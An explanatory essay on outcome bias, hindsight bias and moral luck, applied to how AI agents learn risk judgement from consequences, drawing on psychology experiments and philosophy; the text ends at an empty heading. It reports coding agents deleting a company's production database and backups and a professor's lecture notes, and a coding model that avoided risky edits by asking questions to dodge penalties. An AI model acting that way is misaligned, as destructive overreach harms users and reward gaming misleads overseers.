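# Outcome bias and moral luck when AI systems learn risk judgement from consequences

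## Decisions, outcomes and chance

Most learners, human or artificial, come to favour actions that ended well and avoid those that ended badly. This is an unreliable way to learn about risky actions, because whether any single attempt ends in harm depends partly on chance, and a learner who judges only by the result mistakes some of that luck for good or bad judgement. Psychologists call this error outcome bias. People rate a decision as better or worse because of its outcome even when the outcome adds no relevant information. Philosophers study a related question, moral luck, which is whether someone can deserve more blame because of how things happened to turn out. The problem now also arises for AI agents, which are programs that can delete files or change databases on a user's behalf, because developers train and correct them partly by what happened after they acted.

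### Sound choices and good results

Decision quality is how good a choice was, given the information available at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including any effect of chance. The distinction is basic to decision analysis. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard coined that term to bridge the gap between decision theory and practical problems such as what to do with nuclear waste. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". One judges a bet by its stakes and odds, which are fixed before anyone knows the result.

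The medical essay *I would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong* gives the example of a drunk guest who drives home from a party, which is a bad decision even if the trip ends well. Baron and Hershey wrote a story about the opposite case, a good decision that can end badly. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and a bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from the operation itself. His physician goes ahead with the same information in both versions of the story, but the man recovers in one and dies in the other.

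Two real incidents with AI agents make a similar pair. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single command to a cloud provider, Railway. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* takes its title from the agent's own account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* explains that the backups were lost because Railway kept them on the same storage volume as the data. In the other incident, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

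| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound choice | The physician operates at an 8% risk of death and the man recovers | The physician operates at an 8% risk of death and the man dies |
| Unsound choice | Claude carelessly deletes a professor's notes, and Dropbox still has copies | A coding agent deletes a company's database, and the backups sat on the same volume |

Reading along a row, the choice stays much the same and the luck changes. Had Railway stored its backups elsewhere, the PocketOS deletion would have moved one cell to the left without becoming any more careful. (Who else deserves blame is a separate matter. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway more than the agent, and plenty of people online blamed PocketOS for giving an agent such critical work.)

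The lower left cell, where an unsound choice succeeds, is the most dangerous for a learner because success encourages repetition and the choice tends to go unexamined. A bad result prompts someone to look into the decision, but, as Baron and Hershey remark, people do not usually set up a commission of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

Outcomes are still useful evidence. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* says that consistently better decisions lead to consistently better outcomes, though no single decision guarantees a good one. Baron and Hershey add two ways in which even one outcome can be informative. First, a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a sign that the danger was visible beforehand. Second, an outcome can inform future choices. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns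 something about the share of red cards from each draw. If the deck is an ordinary one and each card is put back, they learn nothing from the draws because they already knew the odds.

An agent that has just taken a risk is usually somewhere between those two decks, because it has some idea of the odds but could be wrong about them. The result may change what the agent should do next time, but not how good its last decision was. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, can calculate how much the agent should change.

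### Probability, severity and expected value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of "risk", two of which are quantitative measures that people easily confuse. One is the probability of an unwanted event, as when a doctor puts the risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life at about 50%. The other is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. An American study of nuclear reactor safety introduced the second sense into risk analysis in 1975, and it has since become the standard technical meaning in many fields. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also defines risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity.

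An agent that learns from experience benefits from keeping its risk estimate separate from severity. The risk estimate is the agent's probability that an action will cause a given harm, and severity is how bad that harm would be. The two require different evidence. A single database loss is fairly good evidence of how bad such a loss is, but much weaker evidence of how often such losses happen.

To calculate expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. A 1% chance of losing 5,000 units and a 50% chance of losing 100 units both have an expected loss of 50. People would experience them very differently, because the second loss happens about half the time and the first may not happen for years.

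Averaging over the possible outcomes can justify the heart operation even though it sometimes kills the patient. Without surgery, the man can expect to live about ten more years. With surgery, he has a 92% chance of living about fifteen more, if the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation. That averages 13.8 years, and he would also have less pain. A patient who especially fears dying during surgery might still refuse. *A Framework for Clinicians to Improve the Decision-Making Process*, a paper on when injured athletes should return to sport, includes the decision maker's values and preferences, along with the uncertainties, among the things a high-quality decision rests on.

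### An agent that skips the check

Suppose an agent has the job of freeing disk space. It finds a folder of old files and can either delete it at once or first check that a backup exists. The check costs 10 units of time or money, so skipping it saves 10. In 99 cases out of 100 skipping does no harm, because there is a backup or because nobody ever needs the files. In the remaining case the owner loses work worth 5,000 units. Suppose too that the check, when the agent bothers with it, always prevents the loss. Compared with checking, then:

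expected value of skipping = 10 − (0.01 × 5,000) = 10 − 50 = −40

Skipping loses an average of 40 units per deletion, but anyone who judged each deletion by its result would approve 99 in 100. Over a typical hundred deletions, the agent would gain 10 units 99 times and lose 4,990 once (the 5,000 minus the 10 saved), for a net loss of 4,000 units.

By the same arithmetic, skipping the check breaks even when the probability of the loss is 10 divided by 5,000, or 0.2%. The agent should check if the probability is higher and can reasonably skip the check if it is lower. To choose correctly, the agent must judge whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, and one or two uneventful deletions will hardly help it distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

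The paper on athletes separates aleatoric uncertainty, the random variation in a problem itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of someone's knowledge. Uncertainty about whether a backup exists is mostly epistemic, because the fact is already settled when the agent reaches the folder and the agent just hasn't checked. The 1% describes the agent's knowledge, in that one of every hundred folders that look the same to it will lead to the loss. According to OR/MS Today, Howard saw probability in general this way, as a statement of what a person knows rather than a frequency in the world.

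The same command can therefore be sound or unsound depending on what the agent knows when it runs it. An agent that has just read a log of last night's completed backup may put the chance of loss well under 0.2%, and then deleting without a further check is fine. Without such a log, the agent lacks that justification, even if the backup turns out to have existed all along.

### Language models, tools and trajectories

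A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. On its own, it can describe how to delete a folder but can't delete it. The simplest definition of an agent, according to Wolfe in *Agent Evaluation*, is a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. A tool is other software that the model can call, such as a program that reads a file or runs a command. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model reads that text and writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

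A trajectory is the full record of one such run, including every tool call, intermediate result and piece of written reasoning. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which it defines as the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent may finish by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. This definition can be too narrow in cases like the deleted folder, where the final state of the disk is just what the user asked for and the harm comes three weeks later, when someone wants a file.

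Agents also vary between runs of the same task, because the model's output varies. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. One run is therefore a sample of what the agent does, just as the result of one deletion is a sample of what deletions lead to.

### Three routes from consequence to behaviour

An action's outcome can change an AI system's later behaviour through rewards in training, lessons the system keeps in memory, or ratings by people or other models. Chance affects each of these differently.

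In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Coding agents mostly train in simulated environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Cursor's commercial coding model, Composer, on its real users. Cursor turns users' responses into reward and can release an updated model about every five hours. The reported measures include whether an agent's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

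Such a signal depends heavily on luck. A user may drop a good edit because the project changed, or keep a bad one because nobody has noticed the fault yet. Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data. Averaging helps, as does subtracting a baseline, the reward that the algorithm expected anyway. But averaging works less well for rare harms. If an agent in training skipped the backup check 100 times, with a 1% chance of loss each time, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the batch held no loss, and every deletion in it would then count in favour of skipping.

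Reward can also mislead even when luck plays no part. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if this had continued, so the team changed the reward. The habit had little to do with whether any particular edit was too dangerous to make, though an observer might have mistaken it for prudence.

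Some agents write themselves advice, or lessons, after a run and read it before later runs. This changes the model's input but not the model itself. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes several such systems. One of them, ReasoningBank, sorts each trajectory by its outcome, then gives the model one instruction for writing up successes and another for failures. Chance can affect this sorting. A careless deletion that did no harm is classed as a success, and the model must then explain what went right, while a sound choice that met a temporary network fault is classed as a failure. Training on large batches at least dilutes a fluke among many other results, whereas a lesson can turn a single run into standing advice. To study the problem, Nakayashiki crossed good and bad decisions with success and failure, producing the same four cells as in the table above.

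When an agent learns from ratings, it learns from a judge's verdict on the consequence. The judge may be a person, another language model or a short program that runs tests, and developers can use the verdict to correct the agent by hand or feed it back as reward. Some of the chance comes from the judge. Anthropic notes that model judges don't always give the same verdict twice and need calibrating against people. Badly specified tests also add chance. In one benchmark, an agent could fail because the test checked for a file in a location that the task instructions didn't specify. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the rules for booking a flight and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure.

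The judge may also know how things turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of Baron and Hershey's first experiment, describes how people rate the same decision more highly after a good result than after a bad one. The verdict then depends heavily on what the judge sees. A judge who saw only the disk at the end of the run would always pass the agent that skipped the check, because the one loss in 100 comes to light later. A judge who waited to see whether anyone missed the files would still pass it 99 times in 100. If either judge also saw the trajectory, they could notice on any of those runs that the agent never looked for a backup.

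## Outcome bias in judging decisions

Suppose an agent reads a log showing that last night's backup completed, reasonably puts the chance of losing anything at 0.1%, and deletes an old folder. The backup turns out to be corrupt, and the owner loses a year of work. One reviewer says that the danger was obvious and that any competent agent would have put the chance of loss at 20%. This reviewer shows hindsight bias, the belief, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Another reviewer shows outcome bias by accepting the 0.1% estimate and agreeing that it justified the deletion, but marking the decision down anyway because the work was lost.

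Baron and Hershey separate the two errors with a small diagram. Learning an outcome can raise a judge's estimate of how likely it was, which then changes the judge's rating of the decision. It can also change the rating directly, without changing the estimate, and only this direct effect is outcome bias in their sense. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to tell judges everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, and vary only the outcome. The size of the bias is the average rating after a good outcome minus the average rating after a bad one, which would be about zero for an unbiased group of judges.

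The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. His subjects read a scenario, learned how it had ended, and estimated the probability that people who didn't know the ending would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people gave. A common explanation, which Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes, is that people looking for the cause of an event focus on the earlier facts that fit the outcome and give little weight to those that pointed the other way. This matters in court because a negligence trial takes place after the harm, when everyone involved knows what happened.

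*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased news writing, treats retrospective criticism as hindsight bias if it ignores how uncertain the outcome was at the time. For example, "It was obvious from the beginning that the policy would fail" is biased, whereas reporting that analysts were divided and that the critics turned out to be right only describes what happened.

### The five experiments of 1988

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). The instructions reminded them to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. Each student saw both endings of each story, spaced well apart in the list. When a physician chose a heart operation with an 8% risk of death, the average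 rating was 0.85 if the patient recovered and −0.05 if he died. Across all seven pairs of stories, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the ending was good. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They rated the two versions the same in the rest, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

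Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. One was unsure, and the other seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, yet each had rated the successes higher on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

The students may have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something, whatever the experimenters told them, but this would not explain why the effect only shrank to 0.48 points when the choice was made by the patient, who had no medical knowledge to misuse. The third experiment was a stronger test because 40 people judged gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was no hidden information to find. In one gamble, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a new scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 on average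 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

People even judged the man partly by the result of a gamble he had turned down. When he took the certain $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

Another possible objection is that people may have taken "a bad decision" loosely to mean one that ended badly, and so answered a different question from the one on the page. For the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore asked 29 people to also predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor. They told participants that the physician making the decision never carried out the operation, so a death couldn't reflect poor surgical skill. The analysis of each rating included only people who wrote at the end of the experiment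 that outcomes should not count toward it. Even among them, good outcomes raised predicted competence by an average of 3.4 points and ratings of the decision by 2.9 (on the 60-point scale), though these effects are small.

The second experiment included a case in which the right answer can be calculated. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability is 20% or more. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 such women, 50 have the cancer and 40 of them test positive, along with 190 of the 950 who don't have it. A positive result would therefore mean a probability of 40 in 230, or about 17%. Because this is below the threshold, the X-ray could not have changed the treatment, and the physician was right to skip it. The 41 subjects rated that decision −1.0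 on average when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer. They rated the decision to order the useless X-ray 16.8 and 11.2 for the same two outcomes. They therefore preferred the worse decision in both cases, and by a wider margin when the woman had cancer.

The same experiment tested whether the bias arises because a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. Subjects rated the importance of various considerations, and for the physicians' choices of surgery they gave more weight to the arguments that the outcome favoured. There was no clear sign of this for the patients' choices or the X-ray cases. Baron and Hershey concluded that attention explains at most part of the bias. They suspected that people were also overusing a sensible rule, that bad results usually come from bad decisions. Some subjects' comments also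 suggested a belief in luck as a personal trait, such as one stating that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

In most of these experiments each person saw both endings, which might have suggested that the ending was supposed to matter. The fifth experiment avoided this by giving each of 111 students only one ending. The students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was ordinary and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown share of red cards. In the key condition, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Because a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it and a black card is a reason to leave, switching was a better decision after losing the first draw than after winning it.

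The students then said whether they would let the classmate choose for them again, and at what price. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. They trusted the luckier classmate more, although that classmate had reasoned worse. This experiment comes closest to deciding how much freedom to give an agent after watching a couple of its runs.

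### The same story with more people

Twenty undergraduates are a small sample for such a well-known result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a 2023 replication with 692 people recruited online. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis beforehand. Each person read one version of the heart operation story and had to answer questions about it correctly before rating the decision. When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 if the patient recovered and 0.45 if the operation failed. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

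Cohen's *d*, a standard measure for comparing such gaps, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The replication found 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same two stories in 1988. The increase isn't good evidence that people have become more biased, because the 1988 students saw both endings and often repeated their first rating, while participants in the replication saw only one. Neither study had a group rate the decision without hearing an ending, so we can't tell from these data whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

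The 2023 participants also differed from those of 1988 on whether the outcome should count. Only 44 of the 2023 participants, about 6%, said that one probably or definitely should not take it into account, and the average answer was above 4 on a 5-point scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some may have thought the question was about an operation's possible outcomes, which do matter. But if most people think results should count, it is less clear that they are failing by their own standards, and the case for calling this a bias rests on Baron and Hershey's argument that the outcome adds nothing once the judge knows the odds. The 44 who said it should not count still gave average ratings of 1.71 for success and 0.96 for failure. The size of that gap is uncertain with so few people, but it is consistent with what the seven students did in 1988.

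The largest test comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a data set built for another purpose, in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. One question used the heart operation story, with one ending per person. The odds changed along with the ending, so that the operation killed 8% of patients in the version where it succeeded and 2% in the version where the man died. A judge who looked only at the odds would have rated the failed operation higher, but participants rated it lower, with an average of 0.88 compared with 1.66 for the successful one. The gap narrowed slightly when the same people answered the question again a few weeks later.

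| The physician's decision to operate, rated from −3 to 3 | Man recovers | Operation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students who saw both endings | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 345 adults who saw one ending | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues, 2,058 adults who saw one ending, with a lower stated risk for the failure | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| The same 2,058 adults a few weeks later | 1.64 | 1.04 |

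The fourfold difference in risk worked against the effect, so 0.78 points probably underestimates how much the outcome mattered to these participants. They didn't correct for that difference when the outcome suggested the opposite judgement. But each participant saw only one figure, and "2%" may not sound much safer than "8%" when seen alone.

Some outcome bias seems avoidable. Sezer and colleagues (2016), cited in the replication, found that people showed less of it if they first had to think about what the decision maker had intended. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision that ended badly from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. They doubt that just knowing about the bias is enough.

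### Coaches, doctors and their next choices

People who judge a decision by its result may choose differently next time, which is a more serious worry than a questionnaire rating that has no consequences. Finding out whether they do requires studying people doing their jobs.

Professional basketball is useful for studying outcome bias because games are frequent and many end within a point or two. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied whether coaches changed their strategy after a game, for example by starting different players. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports that they found coaches more likely to make changes after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, and luck could have reversed the result.

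That near-randomness makes the coaching evidence strong. Although wins and losses weren't randomly assigned, narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike in nearly everything except the result, so the result itself probably made the coaches act. The study can't show what the coaches were thinking, so the outcome bias may not be theirs. A coach may know that the line-up was fine but change it anyway because the owner and the fans are biased by the outcome and expect a response.

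In experiments with money, the experimenter can control luck. König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) found that the outcomes of risky investments affected people's trust in the financial agents who had made the investments, even when chance alone determined those outcomes.

The evidence on doctors is harder to interpret. Choudhry and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2006) studied Canadian physicians who treated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Warfarin prevents many of those strokes but sometimes causes dangerous bleeding. After a patient bled badly on warfarin, the physician's odds of prescribing it to other patients with atrial fibrillation were about 21% lower in the next 90 days than in the 90 days before. Physicians who had seen a patient suffer a stroke without warfarin did not prescribe it significantly more often afterwards. Large trials had already measured both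 risks, so a physician should have learned very little about the drug from one more bleed.

Comparing physicians only with themselves rules out the possibility that the cautious doctors were a different group of people. It doesn't rule out other effects of a bad bleed, such as fear of a lawsuit or new doubts about how well the clinic monitors its patients. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a large fall to no change. Still, the difference between bleeds and strokes suggests that regret may play a part. A physician who prescribed the drug that caused a bleed has an action to regret, whereas a stroke in an untreated patient is easier to blame on the disease. If that is the reason, doctors who learn from their own bad cases will drift towards too little treatment, even though the strokes they fail to prevent also harm patients.

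Manasvini Singh (2021), in *Heuristics in the delivery room*, found a similar reaction over a much shorter interval. After a patient had complications in a vaginal or caesarean delivery, obstetricians were more likely to switch to the other method for their next patient. The next patient's medical needs don't easily explain the switch, since they are unrelated to the previous patient's complications. General caution can't explain it either, because doctors switched in both directions. They may have been reacting to a vivid recent memory rather than concluding that their last decision was wrong. This distinction matters for preventing the switch, because advice on judging a past decision fairly wouldn't help a doctor who never judged it.

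Good and bad luck change how people rate decisions, a finding about as well established as any in this area. There is also good evidence that luck changes later behaviour, at least for coaches. The natural explanation linking the two is that people change their behaviour because they have misjudged the earlier decision. This remains an inference, because none of these field studies or rating experiments measured both how people rated a decision and what they did in their next real choice.

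### Language models as judges

Developers already use language models to grade the work of agents, so it matters whether the models share these biases. One might expect them to, because they learned from text that people wrote, much of it after the outcomes were known.

The first evidence suggested that language models had outcome bias, and more strongly than people. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments from the psychology of moral and legal judgement with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 in place of human subjects. One experiment tested how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility, and Nakayashiki describes the effects in the models as much larger than in people. Part of the gap may arise because repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, which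 makes the same difference look larger on any measure that divides by the spread. All four models are also now several generations old.

A more recent study, *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura and colleagues, 2026), used medical records to examine how seeing a patient's later data affects a model's judgement. According to Nakayashiki, models changed their judgements when they saw the complete timeline. Some change is reasonable, because a later scan reveals what was wrong with the patient. It becomes hindsight bias if the model is asked what a doctor could have concluded on the first day and the scan influences its answer. The 2024 benchmark *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* similarly counts a model as biased if its estimate moves towards the true value once that value appears in the prompt.

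Hindsight can also bias the case record before a judge reads it. Someone who writes up a case after the diagnosis knows which facts mattered and tends to include them. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) reports an experiment on 33 cases in which a model received one extra finding after its first step of gathering evidence. The diagnosis was correct 48.5% of the time when that finding was the one ranked most important in hindsight, but only 3% of the time when it was unrelated. A judge who reads a summary containing the key finding may conclude that the case was easy, even though the hard part was knowing what to look for.

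Removing the answer from the summary isn't enough to prevent this. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of medical tests for AI agents, looked for the words in case summaries that give the diagnosis away. Most were descriptions of symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations, which a filter for disease names would miss. The audit presents its figures as an upper limit on hindsight, because a good description of symptoms written on the day of admission would also point to the diagnosis. A reviewer of agents who works from an incident report instead of the trajectory would have the same problem. A report on the corrupt backup would probably mention in its opening lines a warning that the agent could have found only by opening one log among hundreds.

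Outcome bias in the strict sense, where the odds are fixed, has received less attention. Toubia and colleagues tested it incidentally when they built "digital twins" of their participants. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, a person's answers to the other questions and asked it to reply as that person would. The twins showed no outcome bias on the heart operation. They all rated the decision between "correct" and "clearly correct", and their ratings did not differ significantly between success and failure.

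That result isn't good evidence of sound judgement. The failed operation had the lower stated risk, so a judge who attended to the odds should have rated it higher. The twins' ratings may have reflected neither the odds nor the outcome, or the effects of the two may have cancelled out. Every rating was also near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. Toubia and colleagues wonder whether the model's answers show more trust in doctors than people's do, since its twins also accepted a risky vaccine that 45% of the real participants refused. The model's task was to imitate particular people, so it failed at that task by not showing their bias.

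Newer models look better on a related measure, which is how they choose after a chance failure. In Nakayashiki's experiment of October 2026, 11 language models read a log of hundreds of past runs in which one tool was clearly more reliable than another. They then learned that the better tool had failed on the latest run, and chose a tool for the next one. With nothing else relevant in memory, they switched to the worse tool in only 0.4% of cases. The obstetricians in Singh's study also had plenty of general evidence to weigh against one bad case, but they switched noticeably more often than chance would explain. The comparison is loose, since the models had the full record in front of them and nobody had been hurt. Some of the same models abandoned the better tool far more often when they also read a written lesson based on the failure.

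The models may resist outcome bias because the odds are written down. Nakayashiki also cites Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), who found that language models react strongly to the most recent outcomes when they repeatedly make the same kind of choice. An agent at work seldom has a log of 300 comparable deletions to consult, so its situation is often closer to that of the models in their study. The simplest test for ratings would be to ask a current model to score two trajectories that are identical up to the deletion and state the same 0.1% risk. The backup would work in one and fail in the other. Adding a third version that stops before the outcome would show whether praise for good luck or blame for bad luck distorts scores more, which the human experiments left open.

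## Moral luck and the role of results in blame

Suppose two people leave a party drunk and drive home equally recklessly. One arrives safely, and the other hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Their decisions to drive were equally bad, so rating the second driver's decision as worse would be outcome bias. But many people feel the second driver deserves more blame, and it is less clear that this is a mistake. The law also treats such drivers differently. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) compares two drunk drivers in Massachusetts, one who hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, and one who kills a girl and faces 2.5 to 15 years in prison.

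The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the problem in a 1976 paper called "Moral Luck", and Thomas Nagel replied under the same title. In the later version of that reply, Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, argues that our ordinary ideas about blame conflict. For the two drivers, the conflict is between three claims:

1. Two people can deserve different amounts of blame only if something within their control was different.
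2. Nothing within the drivers' control was different, since neither could control whether a child ran out.
3. The driver who killed the child deserves more blame.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims has to reject the third. The first is a version of what philosophers call the control principle, and it explains many everyday excuses. We stop blaming people when we learn that someone pushed them or that they couldn't have known the facts. The third claim also matches how people react. Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If nothing happened, he would blame himself only slightly, but if he failed to stop in time and killed a child, he would blame himself for the death.

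Nagel lists four kinds of luck that affect moral judgement. Constitutive luck is luck in one's character and temperament. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations one faces, such as living in Germany under the Nazis and having to choose whether to resist. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determined one's choices. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, and is the only kind that differs between the two drivers. The other three matter here mainly because the control principle also threatens judgements that depend on them. Nagel argues that if we subtract everything a person doesn't control, the area left for moral judgement shrinks "to an extensionless point", and he offers no solution.

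Nagel also argues that someone who makes a reasonable decision can still be open to reproach if it turns out badly. The Decembrists, who led a failed revolt against the tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. Because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the soldiers they had persuaded to join them. Nagel thinks that assessing their decision only by what they could have known leaves out part of the moral verdict. In another example, someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, on the way back upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Nagel argues that because they can state both verdicts before learning the result, the difference isn't just a passing reaction to bad news. That separates his view from the bias of Baron and Hershey's students, who let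 outcomes affect their judgements even though nearly all of them said, when asked, that outcomes shouldn't count.

### What the driver deserves

According to Wolf's *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2013), most philosophers reject the third claim. They think that the two drivers deserve equal blame and that our habit of blaming one of them more is inconsistent. In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman explains the habit by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his account, the second driver is to blame for more things, a death as well as the reckless driving, but not to a greater degree. A variation on the case supports this view. If the child reaches hospital alive and results determine blame, the driver's guilt depends on how well a surgeon operates, hours after the driver's last relevant choice. In *The case against moral luck* (2007), Enoch and Marmor argue that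 the control principle is intuitive enough that we would need very strong reasons to give it up, and that defenders of moral luck haven't supplied them.

This reasoning is hard to limit. A third guest might have been just as willing to drive home drunk, but had a car that wouldn't start. That was luck too, so by the same reasoning this guest deserves as much blame as the drivers. Zimmerman accepts this, and holds that a person can be as blameworthy as a killer without being to blame for anything. Many people will find that harder to believe than moral luck. His view also makes blame depend on what people would have done, which observers rarely know.

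Michael Moore, in *Placing Blame* (1997), gives up the first claim instead. In the ordinary sense of the word, people control results without controlling everything that contributes to them. An archer gets credit for hitting the target even though a gust of wind could have spoiled the shot. If control required controlling every contributing factor, nobody would control their choices either. Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck* also defends the view that the driver who kills is more blameworthy. It compares two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, only one of whom is offered one. Most people would blame the judge who took the money more than the one who was never offered any, so they already let luck in circumstances affect blame. It would then be odd to exclude luck in results on principle.

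This is a good reason to doubt the control principle in its strictest form, but it doesn't explain why chance alone should add to what someone deserves. We can credit the archer with the hit and still think no less of a rival whose identical shot was blown off target by the gust.

Norvin Richards, in *Luck and Desert* (1986), argues that results matter as evidence. In real life nobody knows that two drivers were equally reckless. A crash suggests that a driver was drunker or slower to react than one who got home, so it can be reasonable to blame the first more, even though what each deserves depends only on how they drove. One objection is that people still feel a difference when they are told to assume the drivers were exactly alike. Richards could answer that feelings formed in ordinary cases persist even under that assumption. His reply is probably the most useful one for someone reviewing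 an AI agent, though the result adds much less if the reviewer can already see from the trajectory how careful the agent was.

### Agent-regret and the penal lottery

Some of what people feel about the second driver may not be blame. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel worse than any bystander and may want to make amends. People will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he were consoled too easily. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, the regret a person has about something because they did it themselves. Nagel agrees that the driver will feel terrible, but points out that he has nothing to reproach himself for, so this is not yet a case of moral luck.

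Agent-regret lets us say that the death matters without saying that the reckless killer deserves more blame than the lucky driver. The killer may owe the child's family an apology, compensation and a good deal of remorse, while the lucky driver harmed no one and has no such debt. Wolf similarly argues that it is a virtue to take responsibility for the harm one causes, even beyond one's fault.

Williams went further in the case of a painter modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Nobody can tell in advance whether he will succeed, and his deepest feelings about the choice will depend on whether he does. Nagel objects that this doesn't make those feelings moral. If they were, Gauguin could have said truthfully before leaving that becoming a great painter would justify him and failure would make the act unforgivable. If success wouldn't justify him to anyone else, luck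 has affected his feelings but not the morality of his choice.

The law is harder to explain in this way, since murder brings a heavier sentence than attempted murder, not just more remorse. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis imagines a court that makes everyone guilty of attempted murder draw straws. Those who draw the short straw get a heavy sentence and the rest get a light one. All of them face the same risk, so in one sense they receive the same punishment. Lewis suggests that existing law already works like this, with the victim's death or survival taking the place of the straw. If the open lottery would be just, the hidden one might be too, though Lewis was not sure that either is.

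The comparison has some merit. A more dangerous attempt is more likely to kill, so the hidden lottery gives worse odds to people who took greater risks. But although the comparison justifies unequal sentences, it doesn't support the third claim, because a lucky draw doesn't make anyone less blameworthy.

If skipping a backup check carries a 1% risk of loss, a lottery that imposes a penalty of 5,000 units only when the loss occurs has the same expected penalty as a certain 50 units for each unchecked deletion. An agent that knows the risk and cares only about the expected penalty has the same reason to check under both schemes.

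### Wrongness, blame and punishment

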